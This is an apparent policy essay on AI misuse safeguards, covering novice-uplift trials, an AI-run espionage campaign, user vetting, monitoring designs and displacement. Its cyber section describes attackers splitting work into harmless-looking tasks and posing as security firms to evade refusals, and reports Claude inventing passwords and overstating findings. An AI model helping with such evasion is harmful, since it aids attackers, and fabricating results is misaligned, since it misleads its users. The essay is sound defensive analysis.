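AI makes a bigger difference when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On three of the four tests that experts also took, beginners with AI outscored the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. AI users did better than beginners without AI on seven of the eight tests. They did no better on a virology exercise for which everyone received the key scientific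 paper, perhaps because the researchers had already done the searching for them.

Safeguards didn't seem to obstruct these beginners much. Almost 90 percent of AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past them, though that is weaker evidence than a count of refused requests. Zhang and colleagues add that refusals often worked less well than plausible but wrong answers, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. An AI company could hardly adopt a policy of giving wrong answers, since they would also mislead students and doctors.

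Other trials test only planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without an unrestricted version of Claude. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of Beam, a newer model, compared it with the rival model Kimi K3 instead of the internet. Beginners had five hours to write a plan with one model or the other. Those with Beam scored lower, but the trial was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing models is useful if beginners could switch to the rival, but a low score relative to Kimi K3 doesn't mean that either model is safe. These trials also don't show whether someone who writes a good plan could carry it out.

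### Skill, coaching and people with some training

Many people who work in biosecurity believe that laboratory skill still limits attacks. Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and unattractive to use, because attackers can't aim them or control their timing. AI makes some steps easier, but it also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier, so it doesn't yet give attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

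Specialists disagree about how strong the skill barrier is. Olvera asked two of them how many people at American universities could misuse published viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and the other 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how difficult one laboratory stage is and whether anyone would notice a person using the laboratory at night, so the lower estimate relies partly on the risk of getting caught.

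Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, doubts that practical knowledge will stay out of AI's reach. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggests that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they need years of experience to hold that many separate facts in mind, whereas an AI model can do so already. This would explain why o3 did so well on troubleshooting questions. But a beginner would still have to learn to handle equipment without contaminating a sample, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives only modest support to the idea that coaching is enough.

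Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried less about beginners than about people with training, such as a disgruntled researcher. The success formula shows why. In the earlier example, help raised the chance of completing the task from 0.6 to 8 percent for a beginner with a 10 percent chance at the manual stage. The same help would raise it from 5 to 65 percent for someone with an 80 percent chance at that stage. Both become 13 times as likely to succeed, but far more of the trained person's attempts would end in harm.

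*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that users with basic university training in biology may also gain more from AI than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic saw signs of this when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. The errors included guessed quantities and calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

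In another of these tests, five biologists with doctorates each paired with an expert in using AI and planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant diseases. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise suggests that AI can replace much of the knowledge that separates one trained biologist from another, though there were only five teams and nobody had to carry out the plans.

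Anthropic treats its recent models as if they could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce a known chemical or biological weapon. It calls this a cautious assumption because it can't be sure the models have reached that level. The laboratory trials don't settle this, since they excluded people with more than a little experience. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, although experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

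The manual step may also shrink. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, while humans do the laboratory work. Automated laboratories could eventually take over much of that laboratory work. A safeguard that relies on a manual step would then need somebody to control access to the machines.

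### The human share of a cyberattack

Breaking into a computer network involves almost no physical work, so an AI agent can do nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own.

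The humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and deciding which data to steal. Anthropic gives two examples of how long this took:

| Stage | AI's work | Human's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

The steps left to the attackers were approvals, which they were glad to give. Removing a ten-minute approval from four hours of work would barely have shortened the operation. In biology, by contrast, a beginner may fail at the step the AI leaves to them.

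Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers more than the approvals did. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. This friction was accidental, like the work of searching paper court records, and it will shrink as models become more reliable. Detection was a more deliberate obstacle. The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them, and Anthropic closed their accounts over the following ten days.

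The case also shows a weakness in judging one answer at a time. The attackers divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and said they worked for security companies. A model can give only acceptable partial help with each task and still contribute most of an attack.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate for one campaign, and the company can see only what people do with Claude. Later reports point in the same direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, it says AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. In one of its cases, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation to produce tools for breaking into computers.

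In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones. They now differ in orchestration, meaning how well they organise the AI's work. The sample leaves out anyone who escaped detection, but if the finding holds more widely, leaving a technical step to the attacker will give less protection than it once did.

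An AI company can still withhold part of the technical work. Claude Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for security flaws, which programmers need to do to fix them, but blocks many riskier requests. Anthropic plans to relax these limits for vetted users. An attacker who finds a flaw with Fable 5.1 may still have to turn it into a working attack, which can be hard without the skill. If another AI tool can do that in an hour, the restriction delays the attacker by only about an hour.

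## Identity checks, fees and paperwork

Vetting users, as Anthropic plans to do for Claude Fable 5.1, screens them in two ways. Some applicants fail the review, and others never apply because it isn't worth the trouble. The trouble of applying can therefore deter people who would misuse the model, but it only sorts them from legitimate users if they find it greater, relative to what they stand to gain, than legitimate users do.

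### Ordeals

The economic theory of screening comes from welfare payments, where a government wants to help people in need but can't easily identify them. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses "ordeal" for a requirement that burdens applicants and directly benefits nobody, such as a tedious form. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of well-being to one applicant and 10 to another. An ordeal that takes away 11 units keeps the second applicant from applying, while the first is still 89 units better off. The government can then afford larger payments for people who need them. An ordeal that doesn't separate applicants in this way is sludge, a burden without that benefit.

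Sorting works better still if the ordeal is less of a burden for needy people than for others. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of public health insurance that pays only for treatment in hospital. Most seriously ill people would want to be there anyway, but hardly anyone else would. The rule still denied coverage for home care to a little girl with a brain infection who wanted to be at home, until President Reagan had it waived for her.

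Misuse of AI can turn this argument around, because the person a company most wants to stop may also want the tool most. If access is worth 100 units to a saboteur and 10 to a curious student, an ordeal that costs 11 stops the student. To stop the saboteur and admit the student, the friction f has to differ between them by more than the value v does:

f(saboteur) − f(student) > v(saboteur) − v(student)

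Here the ordeal would have to burden the saboteur over 90 units more than the student, which a form that takes everyone an hour can't do.

### Queueing for benefits in Indonesia

In *Self-Targeting* (2014), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested an ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages. The government offered poor families about $130 a year for six years, and judged poverty by asking about 30 things, such as the roof of the house and whether the family had a motorcycle. In a random half of the villages, officials visited households that seemed likely to qualify and enrolled those that passed. In the other half, families had to travel up to a few kilometres to a registration site and queue for the same test.

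Poor families were much more likely to make the trip. At the 5th percentile of household spending, 61 percent applied, compared with 39 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the 95th percentile. Among the poorest twentieth of households, 16 percent received benefits where they had to apply, compared with 7 percent where officials came to them. In the richer half, who should have received nothing, the shares were 1 percent and 2.5 percent. Requiring households to apply was a clear improvement, though 84 percent of the poorest twentieth still got nothing.

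One might expect richer people to stay away because their time is worth more. Alatas and colleagues conclude that the main reason was the test at the end of the queue, which richer families expected to fail. If p is the chance of passing and b the value of the benefit, a family applies when

p × b > c + f

Six years of payments total $780, so applying is worth an expected $312 to a very poor family with a 40 percent chance of passing and $39 to a comfortable family with a 5 percent chance. If each family would pay $50 to avoid the trouble of applying, that trouble deters only the comfortable family.

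The researchers also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. Longer trips reduced applications, but poor families dropped out about as readily as rich ones. Transport may be part of the reason, since extra distance adds more travel time for someone walking than for someone taking the bus.

A company that vets AI users should therefore worry less about the length of its form than about whether people with bad intentions expect the review to catch them. Even a likely rejection won't discourage everyone, because if b is enormous, a 5 percent chance of getting through still justifies an afternoon of paperwork.

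### Closed offices in the United States

The American evidence suggests the opposite. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied 118 closures of local Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. These offices don't make the medical decisions, so closing one made applying harder without changing who qualified. They compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost theirs at least two years later.

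The closures reduced applications by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits by 16 percent. The extra trouble mostly turned away people who qualified. Each quarter, there were 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per postal area, so nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about 55 percent of applications in the comparison areas.

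| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Rejected at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, might recover | 17% |
| Approved at first, not expected to recover | 3% |
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| College graduates | 5% |
| Earned up to $5,000 a year before applying | 11% |
| Earned more than $25,000 a year | 4% |

(Deshpande and Li read changes in logarithms as percentages, which overstates large falls. The 34 percent is closer to 29.)

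The extra trouble looks small. The drive to the nearest office took about 10 minutes longer, the wait there took 5 minutes longer, and claims took three more days to process. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 percent of the fall in applications to the longer drive and 54 percent to crowding at the remaining offices. The people who gave up behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, though many of them had earned very little.

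The closures did an estimated $5.40 of harm for every dollar of benefit. This estimate is based on the government's standard for who deserves help. If only the most severely disabled people deserve it, the closures did more good than harm, because few of those people gave up.

The type of burden probably explains much of the difference from Indonesia. The Indonesian families had to travel and wait, and had a rough idea of whether they would pass. American applicants have to gather medical records and describe their condition in detail, which is harder for people with little schooling. A form that asks security researchers to document their professional work could have the same effect. A large company can give the form to its compliance department, while a self-taught volunteer who maintains free software may not know what the reviewers want.

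### What a name adds

Showing a passport takes an honest user and a saboteur the same ten minutes. The difference is that the saboteur has now left a name. If t is the time the check takes, q the amount by which it raises a person's chance of punishment, and L the loss from that punishment, then

f = t + q × L

Suppose the police would trace 5 percent of attackers without the identity check and 50 percent with it, and that an attacker would give 10,000 hours of work to avoid prison. The check then deters the attacker as much as about 4,500 hours of extra work would. An honest user spends ten minutes on it and takes on a small risk of a false accusation or a leaked passport scan. Making a form longer could not create such a large gap between the two.

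The attacker shows the passport only once, but the risk of exposure grows with each misuse, because each one is another chance for someone to connect it to the same name. If the company never reviews what vetted users do, though, that chance, q, is close to zero. The threat of exposure also does little to deter hackers who work for a foreign government that will protect them, or someone who doesn't expect to survive an attack.

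### Pesticide sellers as gatekeepers

Shopkeepers can screen customers without any documents. In Sri Lanka, 14 to 20 percent of people who poison themselves with pesticide have bought it from a shop for that purpose. To find out whether sellers could recognise these buyers, researchers compared 50 of them with 200 ordinary customers. Of those buying for self-harm, 28 percent were intoxicated, compared with 0.5 percent of the others, according to a table in *The role of alcohol use in pesticide suicide and self-harm* (Schölin, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The other warning sign was not being a farmer. *Factors associated with purchasing pesticide from shops* (2020), which reports the comparison, found one or both signs in 72 percent of those buying for self-harm and 2.5 percent of the rest.

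That makes the signs about 29 times as common among people at risk, twice the ratio Herley gave for mammograms. But 0.5 percent of 200 customers is one person. After adjustment for other factors, intoxication multiplied the odds by somewhere between 1.7 and 783.

The 2020 report also states that 93 percent of intoxicated buyers were at risk. That figure would mislead a shopkeeper, because the researchers chose one buyer at risk for every four others. If the real proportion is one customer in 1,000, a seller who acts on either sign will question about 35 harmless customers for each one at risk. Refusing to serve all of them would be hard to defend. But even signs this weak can justify friction, such as asking a few questions about the crop or suggesting that the customer come back later with a relative, because these steps are little trouble for a harmless customer.

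*Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* (Weerasinghe, Konradsen and colleagues, 2018) reports on two hours of training given to 28 sellers in 14 shops. In the three months before the training, three sellers had refused four sales for fear of self-harm. Three months afterwards, 15 of the 25 sellers the researchers could interview again had turned away 21 people, most of them drunk. Sellers heard from neighbours that they had prevented at least seven attempts. They also heard of two people who bought pesticide from an untrained seller after being refused, and of two others whom busy sellers had failed to recognise.

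The pilot tested whether sellers would accept the training and act on it, and they did. It couldn't show whether fewer people poisoned themselves, because it had no control group and relied on what sellers remembered and were willing to say. The researchers also didn't ask ordinary customers how they felt about the questions. Even if sellers acted on every sign and nobody went elsewhere, they would prevent only about 10 to 14 percent of pesticide self-poisonings, because most people who poison themselves with pesticide didn't buy it for that purpose.

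The Sri Lanka Clinical Trials Registry's *Trial of Pesticide Vendor Training to Reduce Pesticide Self-poisoning in Rural Asia* (2019) describes a full trial that was meant to settle the main question. Thirty areas would start the training one after another in random order. Researchers would count hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning and for other self-harm, to see whether people switched to other methods. The trial was due to end in December 2022, but the registry lists no results.

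Rural sellers knew most of their customers personally, while urban ones mostly served strangers and had less time to ask questions. Like an extremely busy urban shop, an AI company mostly serves strangers and has little time to question them.

### A separate service for dangerous biology

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a company might combine an identity check with surveillance and a higher price. It dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Greenblatt assumed that clever users would always find ways to talk a model out of its refusals, and therefore looked for protection that didn't depend on refusals.

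1. The company removes sensitive biology from the training data of its ordinary model, and checks that the model really knows little about the subject.
2. It offers a second model, trained on the missing material, through a separate service.
3. Users of that service submit a passport or similar identification and pay perhaps five times the normal price.
4. Several different AI monitors look for requests related to bioterrorism and for attempts to get around the safeguards.
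5. Human experts read the most suspicious requests.
6. If they find evidence of an attempt, the company bans the user permanently. Cases of suspected bioterrorism also go to the FBI.

Greenblatt's arithmetic shows how weak the monitors can be. Suppose a weapon takes 100 requests, and the company can afford to have experts read one request in 1,000. If the monitors pick out each dangerous request with a probability of only 5 percent, the chance of catching the user before the hundredth is

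1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The identity check makes one detection enough to stop the user. Without it, the user would lose about five accounts over the 100 requests and open new ones.

The calculation depends heavily on the number of requests. Someone who needs only ten has a 60 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Greenblatt thinks hundreds or thousands would probably be necessary, but acknowledges that this might be a crux. AI agents may have lowered the number since then, because they can work through a long project from a single instruction. A company would have to monitor each of an agent's steps as well as the user's messages.

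The formula also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected. An attacker who finds wording that the monitors miss may be able to use it 100 times. Greenblatt proposes varying the monitors and hiding parts of the text from some of them, so that no single trick works on all of them. Attackers also can't practise much on the real service, because a failed attempt gets them banned. But they could practise on a copy built from open-weight models, so Greenblatt wants testers to try this before the company relies on the system.

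The risk also grows with the number of people who try. If 200 people tried, the chance that at least one would finish would be about 70 percent. Greenblatt therefore suggests that the company should have to shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts that used the service.

The high price is a less important safeguard. It gives people a reason to use the ordinary model when they can, and it pays for the experts, but it would hardly deter a terrorist. If the price of 1,000 requests rose from $100 to $500, a graduate student might notice the increase more than a well-funded group would. Fees are better at deterring spam than weapons development. Requiring a card payment may deter misuse more by identifying the payer than by charging them.

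Honest biologists would lose some privacy. If one in 1,000 harmless requests goes at random to a human expert, someone who makes 2,000 such requests has an 86 percent chance of having at least one read. For moderately suspicious requests, Greenblatt also suggests sending the user to a weaker model, much as Anthropic later did with some biology questions to Claude Fable 5.

The same design doesn't fit cybercrime, because a company can't remove hacking ability from a model that has to write software. The damage from cybercrime also builds up over many requests. Greenblatt guesses that keeping it below $100 million might only require stopping a model from answering more than about 100,000 criminal requests. A company could start without identity checks, estimate the damage from the requests it catches, and add the checks if the total grew too large.

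### Vetted access for security work

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for cybersecurity, but only for the riskier uses, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI added higher tiers two months later for people willing to prove more about their work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

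OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The conditions for individuals appear in OpenAI's help pages and in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The rules on sharing and targets apply to organisations and come from an earlier OpenAI help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Government identification and a check by an outside company, Persona | Connects the account to a real person |
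| A review of the intended use | Lets OpenAI turn down people whose purpose looks risky |
| A passkey stored on a physical device, since 1 September 2026 | Makes a vetted account hard to steal |
| No resale, and no access for customers or other outsiders | Keeps one approved account from serving many people |
| Work only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test | Separates authorised testing from intrusion |

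The passkey keeps the identity check useful, since the check would identify the wrong person if someone stole the account. Members without a passkey go back to ordinary users' access. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI is also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

OpenAI doesn't expect the checks to stop all misuse. Its Japanese application form for companies, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, describes them as a way to reduce the risk considerably when combined with OpenAI's other safeguards. That claim is reasonable, and the Indonesian experiment suggests that the other safeguards matter at least as much as the form. To judge the programme, an outsider would need to know how many genuine defenders OpenAI turns away, how long the others wait, and how many vetted accounts it later closes for abuse, none of which can be worked out from the number of approved members.

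### The burden on honest users

A serious objection from security professionals is that defenders follow the rules, fill in the forms and wait, while criminals use a stolen account or another model. Delay can also do harm, as it may have for the Philadelphia patients who had to wait for a drug, and a hospital under attack can't wait a week for approval. Some honest people can't pass the checks at all, such as those who have no passport or live in a country the company restricts. Daybreak also excludes talented 17-year-olds because it accepts only adults.

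Even people with the right documents can be refused access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant who wanted to switch from a competitor's coding tool to OpenAI's describes passing the identity check and still not getting access. Support replied that staff couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme didn't allow retries or appeals at that time. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason that it didn't want to reveal. But a rule against appeals is worrying because, in the American disability figures, the people who would have won on appeal were the most likely to give up.

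OpenAI's criteria also go beyond safety. They include the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that favours well-known researchers over equally harmless beginners.

A partial reply is that rejected applicants keep the ordinary model, so they lose only the extra access. That loss may be small for someone who reviews source code, but someone who has to show that a flaw is exploitable before a manager will pay to fix it may need the extra access for all of their work.

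Vetting also happens once, whereas approval prompts and refusals interrupt the same person repeatedly. A defender who spends an hour on an application and then works unobstructed for a year is better off than one who has to justify requests to the model every day. This benefit to defenders is probably the best argument for vetted access.

Companies can reduce the remaining burden without making the check easier to fool. When the disability offices closed, crowding did far more damage than distance, which suggests that hiring enough reviewers would help more than shortening the form. A university or an employer could vouch for someone without a passport, though that wouldn't help people who work alone. Letting applicants appeal to a human would help those whose honest work looks unusual.

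Some burdens may be wrong no matter how well they sort people. The symposium *Ethics of Economic Ordeals* raises this question about humiliation and physical pain. In a milder case, Greenblatt's proposal would have the company consider temporarily banning people closely associated with a banned user, which could lock an innocent colleague out of their research.

Whether a check is worth its burden depends heavily on the harm it prevents. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the check turns away 90 percent of the attackers and 10 percent of everyone else. It rejects 90 attackers and 990 honest people. If access was worth $500 to each honest person, they lose $495,000 in total, so the check is worthwhile only if each rejected attacker would have done more than $5,500 of damage on average. By that measure, vetting is easily justified against attacks on hospitals but not against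 petty fraud. If half of the rejected attackers do the same damage with another tool, the break-even damage per attacker doubles to $11,000.

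## How determined people and AI agents get around friction

An attacker who fails OpenAI's identity check can switch to another AI model, split the work into requests that need no special access, use somebody else's approved account, or find a way to disable the safeguard. Most ways around friction resemble one of these four.

| Route | What happens to the added cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a substitute | The person pays the cost of the other route instead | Crawlers moved to Brazilian addresses when a library blocked Chinese ones |
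| Splitting the action | Each part stays below the limit or looks harmless | Hackers divided an espionage operation into small technical tasks |
| Handing it to someone else | Another person pays | Spammers could have left email puzzles to the owners of hijacked computers |
| Disabling the check | The person pays once, and later actions are free | Factory workers defeat guards that interrupt their work |

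A company can counter splitting by adding up what each user does, and it can move a check to where the user can't disable it. But it has much less control over a substitute that someone else supplies.

### A supply that moved abroad

In the mid-2000s, American states passed laws to make it harder for small domestic laboratories to produce methamphetamine from certain cold medicines. The laws moved those medicines behind the pharmacy counter, limited how much a customer could buy and often required identification, which took someone with a cold a few extra minutes. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated the laws' effect from their different start dates. The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36 percent, with no clear change in how much methamphetamine people used.

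Mexican producers increasingly supplied the American market. The US Drug Enforcement Administration counted nearly 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 and 890 in 2019. Deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from under 2,000 in 2010 to more than 32,000 in 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many of those deaths also involved fentanyl, so the pharmacy rules can't be blamed for them, but the rules did not make methamphetamine scarce.

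They did reduce the fires and child poisonings that home laboratories cause, since imported drugs don't bring those dangers into American homes. In the substitution formula, the share of people who switched (s) was probably close to 1. The relative harm of the substitute (r) was about 1 for drug use and close to zero for domestic laboratory fires.

How quickly suppliers adapt also matters. In May 1995, federal authorities shut down two large suppliers of raw materials for methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price in California rose from $30 to $100 a gram, and related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to normal within four months, and admissions were close to their old level within eighteen, so an evaluation that ended in the summer of 1995 would have overstated the lasting effect.

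Mowshowitz argues that when friction on antisocial behaviour disappears, people often take longer than expected to exploit the change, but then do so quickly. If a company removes a safeguard and sees little misuse in the first few months, that is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard was unnecessary.

### Thieves who stay, move or give up

Criminologists call substitution "displacement". *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, lighting and patrols, and found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations. In 27 percent, crime also fell beyond the protected places or targets. Thirteen studies had enough data to calculate the net result. When crime moved to other places in those studies, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction. Many had once assumed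 that displacement would cancel most of the benefit.

These percentages show how often researchers saw displacement, not how much crime moved. In most evaluations, researchers also looked for displacement only nearby, so they would miss a burglar who moved across town or switched to fraud. Newer reviews have the same limitation and reach similar conclusions. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at crime hot spots and found that nearby crime was more likely to fall than to rise.

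An experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. Homicides and rapes may have fallen by about 5 percent across the city, though this result was less certain. The difference makes sense if thieves can find money on another street, while much violence arises from a particular encounter.

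The engine immobiliser, which keeps a car from starting without the right electronic key, is a better example of friction that worked. The European Union required it in all new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016) estimate in *The Engine Immobiliser* that it halved the risk of car theft in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, even after they allowed for thieves who switched to older cars without one. Owners just turn the key as usual, so the friction falls almost entirely on thieves.

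But the remaining thieves were the more skilled ones. Suppose professionals commit 20 of every 100 thefts, and immobilisers prevent 50 of the other 80. Thefts fall by half, but professionals now commit 40 percent of them. Professionals are less likely than joyriders to abandon a car where the police will find it, so the average theft does more damage than before.

Displacement is probably a bigger problem for AI companies than for the police. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street and learn who lives there, while someone who leaves one chatbot for another only has to open a new browser tab.

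### Free access that students ignored

People who could get around an obstacle don't always bother. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool that bypassed China's internet censorship. Nearly half of them never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Students who also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with prizes, kept reading it after the encouragement ended. The main obstacle had been most students' lack of interest in the news before they had read some of it, rather than the tool's price or inconvenience.

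The Chinese government got a different result when it blocked something people already enjoyed. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, it suddenly cut off the photo-sharing app Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that millions of users obtained software to get around the block. Many of them had shown no interest in politics. The software also let them reach sites that China had blocked for years, and they began to join Twitter, read banned Wikipedia pages and follow political activists.

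Many other Instagram users gave up, so the block worked on them. But those who learned to evade it only had to learn once, and could then reach every other blocked site too, much as a mechanic who disables a guard saves time on all later repairs. People are more likely to do this when an obstacle interrupts a daily habit.

An AI company that abruptly withdraws a popular feature, or starts refusing harmless requests, might similarly push ordinary users to learn workarounds they would never otherwise have looked for. But nobody in these studies was trying to hurt anyone, and the students' indifference is not evidence of how determined actors would behave, since those actors already know what they want.

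### From hours of evasion to expected harm

An AI company needs to know how long a determined person would take to defeat its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could measure this time and convert it into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

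Their company is hypothetical, and the attackers they consider are novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The measurement has five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
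3. The company records how many requests each member has got answered after each hour of trying.
4. It adds time for account bans. A separate team estimates how long a banned user would need to get past the identity check again, because real bans would leave the main team with little time for testing.
5. It combines the results with experts' estimates of how long novices are willing to keep trying.

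The last step produces the estimate of risk:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function w(t) describes how attackers' patience is distributed, so it has the same role as v in the threshold model, where v is the value people put on an action. The function p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds.

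Safeguards change only p(t). Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

In an invented example, each day of useful work with the AI requires four more days of evading safeguards. Someone who spends 30 days therefore makes only as much progress as an unobstructed user would in 6 days.

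| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the AI | Success with the AI, no safeguards | Success with the AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 8% | 1.2% |
| 300 days | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 0.41 | 5.6 | 0.98 |

Uplift is the success rate with the AI minus the rate in the column without it. Safeguards reduce uplift from 5.19 to 0.57 successes per 100 attempts, or by 89 percent. The most patient tenth of attackers accounts for about half of the remaining successes, up from about a third without safeguards.

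Safeguards can also fail suddenly if one person finds and shares a method that makes the model answer everything. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A company that promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. However, the three months come from example settings, and there would be no such margin for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

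The red team therefore keeps working after the release. The hypothetical company also pays for reports of new evasion methods, and it buys methods on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay. Buying these cheap methods could keep the price of evasion high, though sellers might respond by producing more. The company updates its models every 24 hours to block the methods it finds.

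This is a much better basis for a decision than a count of refused requests, because it compares the delay with the patience of the people it is meant to stop. The weakest input is w(t), since a company can pay people to attack its safeguards and time them, but it can't survey would-be terrorists about how many months they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and concede that some of its assumptions are false. They want companies to choose values that overstate the risk, but not by so much that the estimates cause false alarms.

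The method also works poorly when a few answers are enough to do serious harm, because the red team has little to measure and the company has no time to react. And it depends on attackers spending their extra time on this company's safeguards instead of switching to another model.

### The free substitute

The most important alternative to a guarded model is an open-weight one. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but can't monitor what users do with their copies, close their accounts or stop them from altering the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks it received.

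Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and several groups have measured by how much. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

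The gap is wider in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from between six and ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

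These gaps limit how long a safeguard can keep an ability scarce. Suppose a company releases a model that can attack a certain kind of software, and restricts that ability to vetted users. If the gap stays the same, an attacker who fails the vetting can download an open model with a similar ability about half a year later. After that, the attacker faces only the trouble of using the open model, however strict the company's checks are. Software makers can use the six months to find and fix vulnerabilities, but half a year is less useful against a danger that takes many years to defend against.

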